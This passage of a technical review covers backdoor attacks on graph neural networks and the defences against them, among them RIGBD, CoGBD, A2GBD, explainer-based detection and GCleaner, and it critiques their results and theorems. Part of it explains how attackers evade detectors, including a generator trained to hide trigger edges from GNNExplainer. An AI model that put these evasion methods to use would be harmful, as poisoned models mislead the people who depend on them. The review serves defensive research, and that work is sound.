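*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack that combines the constraints of UGBA and DPGBA. Without a defence, the attack's ASR was between 86% and 99% on four graphs, and neither Prune nor outlier detection lowered it much. If this result holds, triggers can resemble both the target and ordinary data with almost no loss of ASR. It needs repeating, though, because several of the reported values for the combined attack are identical to those for DPGBA alone.

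The same paper tested its own defence with a cleaner experiment. It added a penalty for similarity between triggers to the attacker's objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}.$$

With the strongest penalty, $\beta=50$, the undefended ASR on Cora dropped to 59%, from 98.5% with $\beta=1$. Clean accuracy fell from 82% to 71%, which would make a defender suspicious. The same penalty did not reduce clean accuracy on PubMed, and reduced it by under four points on Physics, a network of co-authors. SimGuard still found more than 99% of the triggers in all three cases, so the penalty evidently did not make them diverse enough to avoid detection. For $\beta=25$ on Cora, the paper lists an ASR of 82% after the defence, which would be a serious failure. A misprint seems more likely, because the same row gives a detection rate of 97% and a recovery rate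 of 95%, which are hard to reconcile with such a high ASR.

Yu and colleagues built two attacks that use knowledge of DShield. In AdaDA, which extends UGBA, the attacker also trains a label-free model and pulls the poisoned nodes towards clean members of the target class in that model's representations. AdaCA extends GCBA and does the same with the compressed important features.

| Graph | UGBA, no defence | AdaDA, no defence | AdaDA, DShield | GCBA, no defence | AdaCA, no defence | AdaCA, DShield |
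|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98% | 85% | 4% | 82% | 90% | 1% |
| PubMed | 93% | 89% | 33% | 79% | 88% | 6% |
| Flickr | 95% | 94% | 0% | 60% | 68% | 6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 99% | 87% | 6% | 27% | 20% | 5% |

The extra constraint lowered the dirty-label attack's success rate by up to 13 points but usually raised the clean-label attack's, so the effect depends heavily on the attack and the graph. DShield withstood both attacks. Even the 33% success rate on PubMed is below the 40% that the same triggers reached on a model trained without poison.

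Yu and colleagues say this is because the attacker has to finish the trigger, using their own copy of the label-free model, before the defender trains a different copy on the finished graph, so a trigger that looks right in one copy may not in the other. This protects the defender only if the copies differ enough, and an attacker could train against many copies at once to find a trigger that works in most of them.

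## Random edge dropping, and triggers that leave the edges alone

An attacker can make a trigger's features look ordinary, but an injected trigger can still only change the model's prediction through its links to the target node. If a defender removes those links, the prediction should change back. A clean node usually has several neighbours that support the same label, so losing some of them should affect its prediction much less.

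*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RIGBD, a defence based on this difference. (Zhiwei Zhang, the first author, also led the work on DPGBA and is not the Zhang of SBA.) RIGBD does not depend on what the trigger looks like, so making the trigger resemble the target, as UGBA does, or ordinary data, as DPGBA does, doesn't help to evade it.

### Removing one edge at a time

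The simplest version of edge dropping removes each of a node's neighbours in turn and measures how much the node's prediction changes. On OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers, removing a trigger edge usually changed the prediction far more than removing a clean edge.

This version is slow because the GNN has to recompute each node's surroundings once per neighbour. It took 42.56 seconds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of random edge dropping. It also fails when a trigger has two links to the target, because removing either link leaves the other to deliver the trigger, and the prediction barely changes. With two links per trigger on OGB-arxiv, most trigger edges looked no different from clean ones. Random dropping avoids this problem because some rounds remove both links at once.

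### RIGBD step by step

1. RIGBD trains a GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included, and records its class probabilities $p_i$ for every labelled node $i$.
2. It removes each edge of the graph with probability $\beta$ and computes the probabilities again. It does this $K$ times, which gives $p_i^1, \dots, p_i^K$. If a round removes all of a node's neighbours, RIGBD restores them for that node.
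3. It scores each node by how far its predictions moved in total,
$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\, p_i^k\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$
The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. It sorts the nodes by score and takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class $y_t$. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flags the nodes that score above that point.
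5. It trains a new GNN $f$ to minimise
$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flagged}} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other labelled}} \ell\big(f(v_j),\, y_j\big).$$
The first sum falls as the model becomes less confident that the flagged nodes belong to the target class.

Step 4 needs no estimate of how many nodes the attacker poisoned. On a clean graph, the unstable nodes have mixed labels, so the search stops early and flags very few nodes. RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on six clean graphs. But step 4 assumes a single target class. If an attacker used two, the search would stop at the first two consecutive nodes from the second class, possibly near the top of the list.

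**Leaving out the node's own features.** The GNN in steps 1 to 3 is a GCN without the identity matrix, so each layer combines the features of a node's neighbours but not the node's own. If a node has four neighbours and the model averages all five feature vectors, the node's own features have a weight of 1/5. In a round that leaves two neighbours, this weight rises to 1/3, so the average moves towards the node's own features even if the node is clean. Averaging only the neighbours avoids this drift, because two neighbours chosen at random have, on average, the same mean as all four. The final GNN in step 5 can still use the node's own features.

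The argument holds for one layer, but the tests used two. Without the identity matrix, two layers combine the features of nodes reached in exactly two steps. These include the node itself, through a step to a neighbour and back. A direct neighbour's features drop out unless the two nodes share another neighbour. A trigger of one new node with one link should therefore be almost invisible to the detector, because its features never reach the target. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that RIGBD found 84% to 99% of the nodes poisoned with single-node UGBA triggers. The model may have memorised those training nodes, or the code may leave out the node's own features in only one layer.

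### What the theorems assume

The first theorem formalises the argument about clean nodes by stating that dropping edges does not change the expected output of one layer before the non-linear function. This is exact when the layer takes a plain average over the remaining neighbours. It is approximate for a GCN's weights, because the proof replaces each node's random number of remaining neighbours with its expected value.

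The second theorem limits how far a single round can move a node. It assumes that the label determines the distribution of a node's features, that the individual features are independent of each other, and that none exceeds a bound $B$ in size. The proof also gives every node the same number of neighbours. If $n$ neighbours remain, there are $M$ features and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector, then

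$$P\Big(\big\|h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\big\| \ge t\Big) \;\le\; 2M\exp\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right).$$

Nodes with more neighbours are more stable, as the formula suggests, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much. Nodes in OGB-arxiv have 128 features and an average of about 14 neighbours, or about seven if RIGBD drops half. With these values, the right-hand side stays above 1, and so gives no guarantee, until $t$ is about 1.26 times the representation's maximum possible length.

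Neither theorem shows that a poisoned node is unstable. By the third theorem, a trigger attached by one link loses that link in $K\beta$ rounds on average, which is ten with the default settings of $K=20$ and $\beta=0.5$. It is an assumption that the prediction then changes sharply, though the experiment with single edges supports it for injected triggers.

### Triggers with several links

If a trigger has $m$ links to its target, a round removes all of them with probability $\beta^m$. The chance that this happens at least once in $K$ rounds is

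$$1 - \left(1-\beta^m\right)^K .$$

For $K=20$, this gives:

| Links between trigger and target | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 93.1% |

The high default for $\beta$ therefore matters a lot when a trigger has more than one link. The formula slightly overstates the chance that a node with few neighbours loses the trigger, because RIGBD restores a node's edges if a round removes all of them. For a target with $n$ clean neighbours, $\beta^m$ should be $\beta^m(1-\beta^n)$, so a target with no clean neighbours never loses the trigger.

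Cutting off the trigger in one round may not be enough to expose a poisoned node, because the score adds up all the rounds. In a ten-round test of UGBA on OGB-arxiv, the average score was 10.67 for poisoned nodes and between 0.57 and 0.79 for clean nodes with one to three neighbours. If each trigger had one link, it was cut off in about five rounds, and each of those rounds added about 2.1 to the score. With three links, the expected number of such rounds would fall to 1.25 and the score to about 2.7, still well above the scores of clean nodes. With five links, the score would be about 0.7, no higher than for a clean node. These estimates assume that a trigger with one surviving link works as well as before. The extra links also create a denser pattern, which a structural filter such as TCF might detect.

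Zhang and colleagues tested two links but no more. Random dropping still gave high scores to most of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. When they deleted the flagged nodes and trained an ordinary GNN on the rest, the ASR was almost 40 percentage points lower with random dropping than with single-edge dropping.

### RIGBD's own results

The main tests covered GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six graphs, with triggers of up to three nodes. The table gives the range of ASR across the graphs. ABL, a defence from image classification, isolates the examples a model learns fastest, on the assumption that backdoors are easy to learn.

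| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 75–100% | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Randomized smoothing | 42–58% | 21–54% | 28–51% |
| ABL | 11–20% | 12–34% | 11–87% |
| RIGBD | 0–0.3% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.3% |

Randomized smoothing also drops edges at random, but it classifies the resulting graphs and takes a vote among the predictions. This lowered accuracy on Cora by 9 to 14 points. RIGBD uses these graphs only to find poisoned nodes and then classifies the intact graph, so its accuracy was never more than about one point below that of an undefended GCN and was often slightly higher.

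At least 90% of the nodes that RIGBD flagged in these tests were poisoned. It found between 82% and 100% of the poisoned nodes, except against GTA on Flickr, where it found 69.5%. (That figure is from the paper's table and contradicts its text, which reports more than 80% in every case.) The ASR was still zero in that case, so the final training evidently compensates for missed nodes.

A more severe test used $\beta=0.1$ and only two rounds. RIGBD found 17.4% of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, close to the 19% that the formula gives for one link. Deleting those nodes and training normally left an ASR of about 80%, whereas training the model to reject the target class on the same nodes reduced the ASR to 1.86%. The likely reason is that the missed triggers resemble the detected ones, so training against some of them also protects against the others. SimGuard's finding that trigger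 generators mostly produce near-copies supports this explanation. An attack with more varied triggers would be a harder test.

RIGBD cut DPGBA's ASR from 93% to 4% on Texas, a small graph where neighbours often belong to different classes, although 30% of the nodes it flagged were clean. Edge dropping could plausibly fail on such graphs because clean nodes are less stable there. On Texas, clean nodes with two neighbours averaged a score of 1.48 and poisoned nodes 4.10, a much smaller gap than on Cora (0.66 and 12.70).

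The final training step is also meant to counter triggers that work without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on a graph with every DPGBA trigger removed, then attached triggers to the test nodes. The model assigned 34.72% of those nodes on Cora to the target class, compared with a chance rate of 14.29% for seven classes. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, it assigned 5.4%, compared with a chance rate of 2.5%. A DPGBA trigger can imitate the usual neighbours of nodes in the target class, and even a model without a backdoor treats such neighbours as evidence for that class.

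Filtering only before training, as outlier detection does, can therefore leave some of the attack in place. It is unclear how much remains, because the chance rate assumes that the model predicts every class equally often. RIGBD avoids the problem by using the poisoned nodes as counterexamples, from which the model can learn how a trigger differs from a genuine neighbour.

### A trigger with no edges to drop

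The RIGBD paper leaves out attacks that rewrite the target's own features, on the grounds that injected nodes are more practical for an attacker, a view shared by Dai and colleagues. Pan and Chen tested SPEAR, which does rewrite the target's features, against RIGBD and their own defence, CoGBD (May 2026).

| Graph | SPEAR, no defence | SPEAR, RIGBD | SPEAR, CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 62.3% | 0% |
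| Pubmed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0% |

RIGBD made almost no difference on three of the four graphs. Pan and Chen also repeated the experiment with single edges and found that dropping an edge changed the predictions for SPEAR's poisoned nodes no more than those for clean nodes.

Removing edges does not remove a trigger in the node's own features, however many edges the defender drops. RIGBD's detector also leaves those features out, at least within each layer. Including them would not help much. In the earlier example, losing two of four neighbours raises the weight of the node's own features from 1/5 to 1/3, so the trigger's influence grows and the model becomes more certain of the target class. The model already predicts that class on the full graph, so its prediction hardly changes.

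Pan and Chen do not explain why RIGBD did somewhat better on Cora. Its detector may have had to fit false labels using mainly the neighbours' features, which do not support those labels. It may have memorised a few poisoned nodes in a way that dropping edges disturbed, regardless of the trigger.

### CoGBD and feature-based homophily

An altered node no longer fits its neighbours, and an injected trigger node may not fit the nodes around it either. Pan and Chen base CoGBD on this common effect. Their measure is *feature-based homophily*, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

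$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{feat}}(v) = \text{sim}\Big(x_v,\; \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\Big).$$

CoGBD does not apply this score directly. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and flags the nodes that it reconstructs badly. A two-layer GCN compresses each node and its surroundings into a code. From this code, one small network predicts the node's features, $\hat{x}_i$, and another predicts the combined features of its neighbours, $\hat{m}_i$. The error for node $i$ is

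$$e_i = \|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2 + \alpha\,\|m_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2 + \beta\,\|x_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2 ,$$

where $m_i$ is the true combination of the neighbours' features and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights ($\beta$ has nothing to do with dropping edges here). The first term is large for a node with unusual features and the second for a node with unusual neighbours. The third, which corresponds to feature-based homophily, is large if a node's features differ from what its surroundings suggest. Training minimises the sum of these errors over all nodes.

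By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It treats the unlabelled ones as possible trigger nodes and deletes their edges. It treats the labelled ones as possible poisoned targets and trains the final model to be less confident in their given labels. Unlike RIGBD, it does not have to identify a target class.

Flagging a fixed share catches many honest nodes. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so CoGBD flags about 4,100, but SPEAR poisoned only 565. At least 86% of the flagged nodes were therefore clean. To limit the damage, the final training gives each node a weight based on its error:

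$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} (1-s_i)^a\,\ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{suspicious}} s_i^{\,b}\,\ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is meant to be a suspicion score between 0 and 1, $a$ and $b$ control how sharply the weights change, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second sum. A suspicious node should count less as an ordinary example and more as a counterexample.

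The printed formula for the score instead gives nodes with high errors low scores. The formula is $s_i = \sigma\big(-(e_i-\mu_e)/(\tau\sigma_e)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score changes with the error. With $\tau=0.5$, a node whose error is two standard deviations above the mean gets a score of 0.02. Without the minus sign it would get 0.98, which fits the description in the text, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

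### How well CoGBD works

CoGBD cut the ASR to 2.9% or less for GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on all four graphs. RIGBD left an ASR of up to 13% in the same tests, well above the figures in its own paper. CoGBD's clean accuracy ranged from about one point below an ordinary GCN's to two points above it. The weights in the final training mainly protect that accuracy. Without them, it was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower on OGB-arxiv, while the ASR stayed below 5%.

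On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD detected the following shares of poisoned nodes.

| Attack | Poisoned target nodes found | Trigger nodes found | ASR after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| UGBA | 91% | 100% | 2.9% |
| DPGBA | 86% | 69% | 0.1% |
| SPEAR | 100% | none to find | 0% |

These detection rates are less certain than they look. For UGBA with the same 565 poisoned nodes, another experiment in the paper detects 66% of the targets instead of 91%. The rates for Cora are also too high to come from flagging 3% of the nodes. For UGBA, they imply that about 32 targets and 85 trigger nodes were flagged, 117 in total, but 3% of the training graph is only about 69 nodes. The same problem arises for GTA and DPGBA on Pubmed. Either Pan and Chen flagged more than 3% of the nodes in these cases, or the counts are wrong.

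The experiments also suggest that finding the targets is not always necessary. When CoGBD flagged only 1% of OGB-arxiv, it found all of UGBA's trigger nodes but none of its targets, and the ASR was zero. Deleting the triggers' edges before training was evidently enough. Flagging too many nodes can do harm, as GTA's ASR rose to 24% when CoGBD flagged 10%.

Removing one term of the error at a time shows how much each contributes. The figures are ASRs on OGB-arxiv.

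| Version of CoGBD | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Without the node's features | 0% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Without the neighbours' features | 0.1% | 42.7% | 78.5% | 0.7% |
| Without the homophily term | 23.0% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 0% |

Although SPEAR best illustrates the need for the homophily term, the term made no difference against it, because the other two terms found enough of the altered nodes on their own. UGBA was the most demanding attack, since removing any one of the three terms let it succeed in more than 40% of cases.

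The ASR also depends on $\beta$, which sets the balance between the terms. Under DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, it came close to zero only when $\beta$ was above 2. As with MAD's thresholds, a defender without a copy of the trigger has no direct way to choose $\beta$.

CoGBD also worked with GAT and GraphSAGE as the final model, leaving an ASR of at most 7.5%. However, the ASRs of zero for GAT on Flickr may be weak evidence that the defence works. Clean accuracy there was 40.35% under every attack, which suggests, as with SoftMedian, that the model always predicted the same class. Such a model has an ASR of zero as long as that class is not the target class.

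### Must every effective attack lower homophily?

Pan and Chen present a theorem that, under four assumptions, any effective backdoor attack gives poisoned nodes a lower average feature-based homophily than clean nodes. Two of the assumptions come close to stating the conclusion, so the theorem does not rule out attacks that escape this measure altogether.

The first assumption is that the average homophily of clean nodes is at least as high as the average over the whole graph. If every node is either clean or poisoned, the overall average lies between the averages of the two groups, so the average for poisoned nodes can't be higher than the average for clean ones. This is the theorem's conclusion, except that the theorem also rules out a tie.

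The second concerns $g_v = w_{y_t}-\bar{w}_v$, the direction in which a trigger has to push a node's representation to make the target class more likely. The proof assumes that the combined features $m_v$ of a poisoned node's neighbours point away from $g_v$ on average. That is plausible if the poisoned nodes come from other classes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned nodes and many of their neighbours already belong to the target class, so the assumption may well be false.

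The third applies to feature triggers. The proof splits the change to a node's features into a part along $g_v$ and a remainder at right angles to it,

$$\Delta x_v = c\,g_v + r_v, \qquad c>0,$$

and assumes that the remainder does not raise the node's similarity to its neighbours on average. The stated reason is that the remainder does nothing for the attack, so a rational attacker has no incentive to choose it that way. But an attacker who wants to evade detection does have one. Take $g_v=(1,0)$ and $m_v=(-0.5,\,1)$. A change of $(1,0)$ lowers the inner product with $m_v$, which is the measure of similarity in the proof, by 0.5. A change of $(1,\,0.5)$ pushes just as far towards the target class and leaves the inner product where it was. The measurements use cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the vectors, and SPEAR may alter only a few features, so disguise could be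 harder in practice. The theorem does not rule it out.

For structural triggers, the fourth assumption is that the attack reduces the similarity between a node and its neighbours by some positive amount, which is what needed to be proved.

The case for the claim therefore rests on measurements. The table gives average cosine similarities.

| Graph | Clean nodes | UGBA, trigger nodes | UGBA, target nodes | SPEAR, target nodes |
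|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.177 | 0.158 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| Pubmed | 0.265 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.089 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.310 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.835 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 0.085 |

Every poisoned group is below the clean average, consistent with the claim, but several gaps are small. The 0.02 gap between UGBA's trigger nodes and clean nodes on Cora would be useless for detection if individual clean nodes vary by much more than that, and Pan and Chen do not report the variation. They also compare the poisoned nodes with other nodes rather than with the same nodes before the attack, so some of the gap may reflect which nodes the attacker picked.

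CoGBD nevertheless found every node that SPEAR altered on Flickr, where the average gap was only 0.01. The reconstruction error must have reflected something else there, perhaps the unusual feature values themselves. CoGBD's results are therefore better evidence for its combination of three errors than for the theorem, and an attacker might evade detection by learning to keep all three errors small.

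### Choosing a different response for each node

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A2GBD*, also claim that their defence works without knowledge of the attack type. They note, as Pan and Chen do, that RIGBD fails against SPEAR. They choose between several kinds of repair rather than look for one sign that all triggers share.

A2GBD first ranks the nodes by two scores. The information score combines the model's uncertainty about a node with how unusual the node's degree and local density are. The robustness score measures how far the node's representation moves under small random changes to the graph, such as sampling its neighbours. This score resembles RIGBD's test, but it compares representations instead of predictions.

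A program trained by reinforcement learning then works through the highest-ranked nodes. It receives a reward for improving performance, minus a cost for each intervention, and has three kinds of action:

- It can delete edges between nodes with dissimilar representations or very different numbers of neighbours.
- It can mix a node's features with the average of its neighbours' features, $x_i \leftarrow \eta x_i + (1-\eta)\,\bar{x}_{N(i)}$.
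- It can soften the model's confidence by raising each class probability to the power $1/T$, with $T>1$, and rescaling.

The second action lets A2GBD weaken SPEAR in a way that edge dropping cannot. If the neighbours are clean and $\eta=0.5$, one application halves the attacker's change to the node, and three applications reduce it to an eighth. Against an injected trigger, the same action could copy some of the trigger's features into the target, so the program has to delete the right edges first. The third action cannot change which class has the highest probability, so it can lower the ASR only indirectly, for instance if the softened probabilities influence later training.

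Du and colleagues report that A2GBD consistently lowers attack success on several standard datasets and keeps clean accuracy high. But its independence from the attack type relies on two scores that both use a GCN trained on a clean graph, which is a demanding requirement, although they also say that the program needs no clean graph for its own training. RIGBD and CoGBD need only the poisoned graph. In the paper's notation, the clean and poisoned graphs even have the same set of nodes, and a defender who had both versions could find the altered edges and features by comparing them.

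## Explaining predictions to find triggers and repair trained models

RIGBD and CoGBD both search a poisoned graph for suspicious nodes. A company that classifies whole molecules or transaction networks instead needs to find which graphs are poisoned. For this, researchers have used *explainers*, programs that find the part of an input that most supports a prediction. If a trigger causes a model to put a graph in the target class, the explainer should identify the trigger. A company that downloads a trained model may never see the training data, so researchers have also tried to make the model stop responding to the trigger, sometimes with an explainer's help.

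### How an explainer picks out a subgraph

GNNExplainer, the explainer behind most of this work, gives every node and edge of a graph a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form two masks, $M_V$ and $M_E$, and multiplying the graph by them leaves a weakened version, $G_S$. The explainer starts with random masks and adjusts them step by step to minimise

$$\ell\big(f(G_S),\,y\big) + \lambda\Big(\|M_E\|+\|M_V\|+H(M_E)+H(M_V)\Big),$$

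where $y$ is the class to be explained and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. The first term is small if the model still predicts $y$ from what is left of the graph. The next two penalise large masks. $H$ is the entropy, which is highest for values near one half, so the last two terms push each value towards 0 or 1. The nodes and edges that end up near 1 form the explanation.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, Jiang and Li (2022) made an early attempt to use such explanations against backdoors. They measure how much the probability of the predicted class falls when they delete the explanation (*fidelity*) and when they keep only the explanation (*infidelity*). A trigger should give a high fidelity and a low infidelity, because the prediction depends on it and on little else. Their *explainability score* combines the two. They flag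 any graph that scores above the highest-scoring graph in a small clean set, delete its most important edges and classify it again. They estimate how many edges the trigger has from how unevenly the importance is spread, since a small trigger concentrates it in a few edges.

### Seven measurements and a vote

Deleting the explanation removes the trigger only if the explainer has found it. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives examples in which explainers often did not find it. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges and only trigger nodes. On PROTEINS it mixed trigger and ordinary parts, and on DBLP, a set of citation graphs, it missed most of the trigger's edges. Two other explainers were no more consistent.

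They therefore use the explanation as one source of evidence among several. Their method computes seven measurements for every training graph, some of which describe the explainer's process rather than its output.

| Measurement | Definition | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | highest class probability when the model sees only the explanation | higher |
| Explainability score | fidelity minus infidelity, computed from all class probabilities | higher |
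| Connectivity | share of node pairs in the explanation that have an edge | higher |
| Node degree variance | variance of the number of neighbours over the whole graph | higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | the same within the explanation | higher |
| Elbow | step at which the explainer's loss falls most sharply | earlier |
| Curvature | how far the loss has fallen by that step, as a share of its total range | higher |

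(The printed formula for connectivity divides by the number of nodes instead of the number of pairs, so it can exceed 1.)

The last two measurements assume that an explainer finds a strong trigger quickly. With small triggers, the loss instead falls later and less sharply than for clean graphs. Downer and colleagues therefore use each measurement's distance from the clean average, in standard deviations. Keeping the sign of this distance, as the printed formula does, would leave the ranking of graphs unchanged, so they presumably ignore the sign in practice.

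The defender needs 50 graphs known to be clean. The method flags a graph as poisoned when enough of its measurements, by default two, lie beyond the most extreme quarter of the clean values in the expected direction. Fifty graphs is a lot for small datasets such as MUTAG, which has only 188. With 20 clean graphs, the best average result against random triggers was slightly worse.

The tests covered six graph datasets and three GNN designs, with a fifth of the training graphs poisoned. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of poisoned graphs that a method flags with the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned. XGBD, an earlier detector, checks the model's loss on the explanation alone.

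| Attack | Trigger | F1, two votes | F1, explainability score alone | F1, XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | random subgraph | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label | random subgraph, correct labels | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 3 or 4 nodes in a naturally recurring pattern | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| TRAP | changes chosen for each graph by gradients | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| LIN | random subgraph placed on unimportant nodes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
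| Adaptive | edges that the explainer ignores | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Downer and colleagues report that their method beat both older methods in 34 of 36 combinations of attack and dataset. However, two of the 36 have no results, because Motif-Backdoor did not work on them, and the method lost in two others, so it won 32 out of 34. This count uses the best number of votes for each combination. With two votes throughout, the method wins 30 times.

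The accuracy figures in the same paper suggest that far more than the stated 20% of the scored graphs were poisoned, which would inflate the F1 scores. When all seven measurements had to agree, the method flagged almost nothing. A detector that flags nothing is correct only on the clean graphs, so its accuracy equals the share of graphs that are clean. The method's accuracy in that setting was 53% for SBA and 13% for the clean-label attack, which implies that about 47% and 87% of the scored graphs were poisoned.

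Flagging every graph in the clean-label test would then have given an F1 of about 0.93, well above the method's 0.78. For SBA it would have given 0.64. The averages for SBA with three votes imply that the method found roughly 84% of the poisoned graphs and wrongly flagged about 21% of the clean ones. If only 20% of the graphs were poisoned, then at those rates half of the flagged graphs would be clean and F1 would be about 0.63.

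The thresholds themselves cause a high rate of false alarms. Each of the seven measurements votes against about a quarter of clean graphs. If the measurements were independent, 56% of clean graphs would receive at least two votes and 24% at least three. They are probably correlated, which changes these figures, but a defender with few training graphs should be careful about deleting everything the method flags.

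**An attack on the explainer.** The adaptive attack in the last row of the table trains a generator to add edges that GNNExplainer overlooks:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on clean graphs.
2. The generator scores every missing edge of a graph and adds the one with the highest score.
3. The attacker runs GNNExplainer's optimisation on the altered graph and reads off the mask values of the added edges.
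4. The attacker updates the generator to make the sum of these values as small as possible.
5. The attacker uses the generator to build complete triggers, retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data and repeats the process.

With two votes, the detector's average F1 was 0.72 against this attack, compared with 0.79 against SBA, so hiding from the mask helped the attacker only a little. But the generator is trained only to hide its edges from the mask, and the detector also uses other measurements. In borderline cases with exactly two votes, the elbow and the curvature each supplied 22% of the votes against this attack, more than any other measurement. An attacker who also trained the generator to keep the loss curve normal would be a much harder test of the method.

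These experiments used only structural triggers, and Downer and colleagues could not test GTA because of problems with its source code. Three of the measurements count edges, so they would probably help little against a trigger placed only in node features.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Detecting poisoned graphs does not help someone who has only the finished model. The obvious remedy is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little longer on clean examples. But a backdoored model already classifies most clean graphs correctly, so fine-tuning does little to change the weights that respond to the trigger.

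Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this with GTA on PROTEINS in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*. (Jiale Zhang is not the Zhang of SBA or RIGBD.) They also tested *distillation*, in which the original model learns to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, the teacher. Before any repair, the ASR averaged 94% and clean accuracy 74%.

| Model | Fine-tuning, 5% clean data | Fine-tuning, 20% | Distillation, 5% | Distillation, 20% |
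|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84% | 63% | 72% | 59% |
| GAT | 86% | 39% | 79% | 23% |
| GIN | 42% | 23% | 41% | 21% |

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring the ASR below 25%, but in this table 20% was enough only for GIN. With 5% clean data, fine-tuning left GIN with an accuracy of 60%, no better than always guessing the larger class.

A thief may use the same two operations to remove an owner's watermark. GCleaner and GraphNAD, the two repair methods below, try to make better use of a small set of clean data.

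### Recovering a trigger and unlearning it

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed in *No Matter What You Do* that a backdoored model gives different graphs very similar representations when the trigger is attached to them. The average similarity between triggered graphs was 0.42 on a model with no backdoor and between 0.79 and 0.91 on models backdoored by four attacks. Their method, GCleaner, searches for a pattern with this effect without needing to know the target class.

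1. GNNExplainer ranks the nodes of each clean graph by importance, and GCleaner replaces the least important few with a generated subgraph.
2. A small network generates this subgraph's features and edges from the features of the nodes it replaces.
3. GCleaner trains the generator to minimise
$$\sum_{p,q}\max\Big(0,\; T-\cos\big(f(G'_p),\,f(G'_q)\big)\Big),$$
where $G'_p$ and $G'_q$ are two clean graphs with the generated pattern attached and $T$ is the similarity they should reach. (The paper's version has an extra minus sign, which would push the graphs apart.)

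Putting the pattern in an unimportant part of the graph helps distinguish the backdoor from an ordinary weakness of the model. If the pattern changes the model's answer while the important parts are still present, it probably triggers the backdoor.

The second stage removes the model's response to the pattern. GCleaner fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and freezes it as the teacher $f_T$. The original model is the student $f_S$, and its training minimises

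$$\|f_S(G')-f_S(G)\|^2+\|f_S(G)-f_T(G)\|^2+\lambda\sum_l \big\|M_l(G')-M_l(G)\big\|.$$

The first term trains the student to give a graph the same output with and without the pattern. The second keeps the student's outputs on clean graphs close to the teacher's. In the third, Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute $M_l$, a heat map of the nodes that matter most after layer $l$. This term is small if the pattern does not draw the model's attention away from the rest of the graph.

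In a test of SBA on AIDS, the first term alone cut the ASR from 96% to 10%, but accuracy fell from 97% to 79%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 92%, with an ASR of 13%. All three terms together gave 95% accuracy and an ASR of 7%.

The main tests used clean data equal to 3% of each dataset (about 60 graphs for AIDS). They covered SBA, GTA, Motif-Backdoor and an attack that places a random subgraph on the most important nodes. The table gives ranges across these four attacks.

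| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79–91% | 0–3% | 68–70% | 67–68% |
| COLLAB | 77–83% | 2–5% | 79–80% | 77–79% |
| AIDS | 96–99% | 2–7% | 95–98% | 95–96% |
| Fingerprint | 94–100% | 3–7% | 60–62% | 59–61% |

ABL, which tries to isolate and unlearn poisoned examples, left ASRs between 11% and 55%. "Prune" left 19% to 97%, but it is the filter for dissimilar nodes described earlier and does not remove neurons from the model. The comparison omits plain fine-tuning, which matters because GCleaner's teacher is a fine-tuned model.

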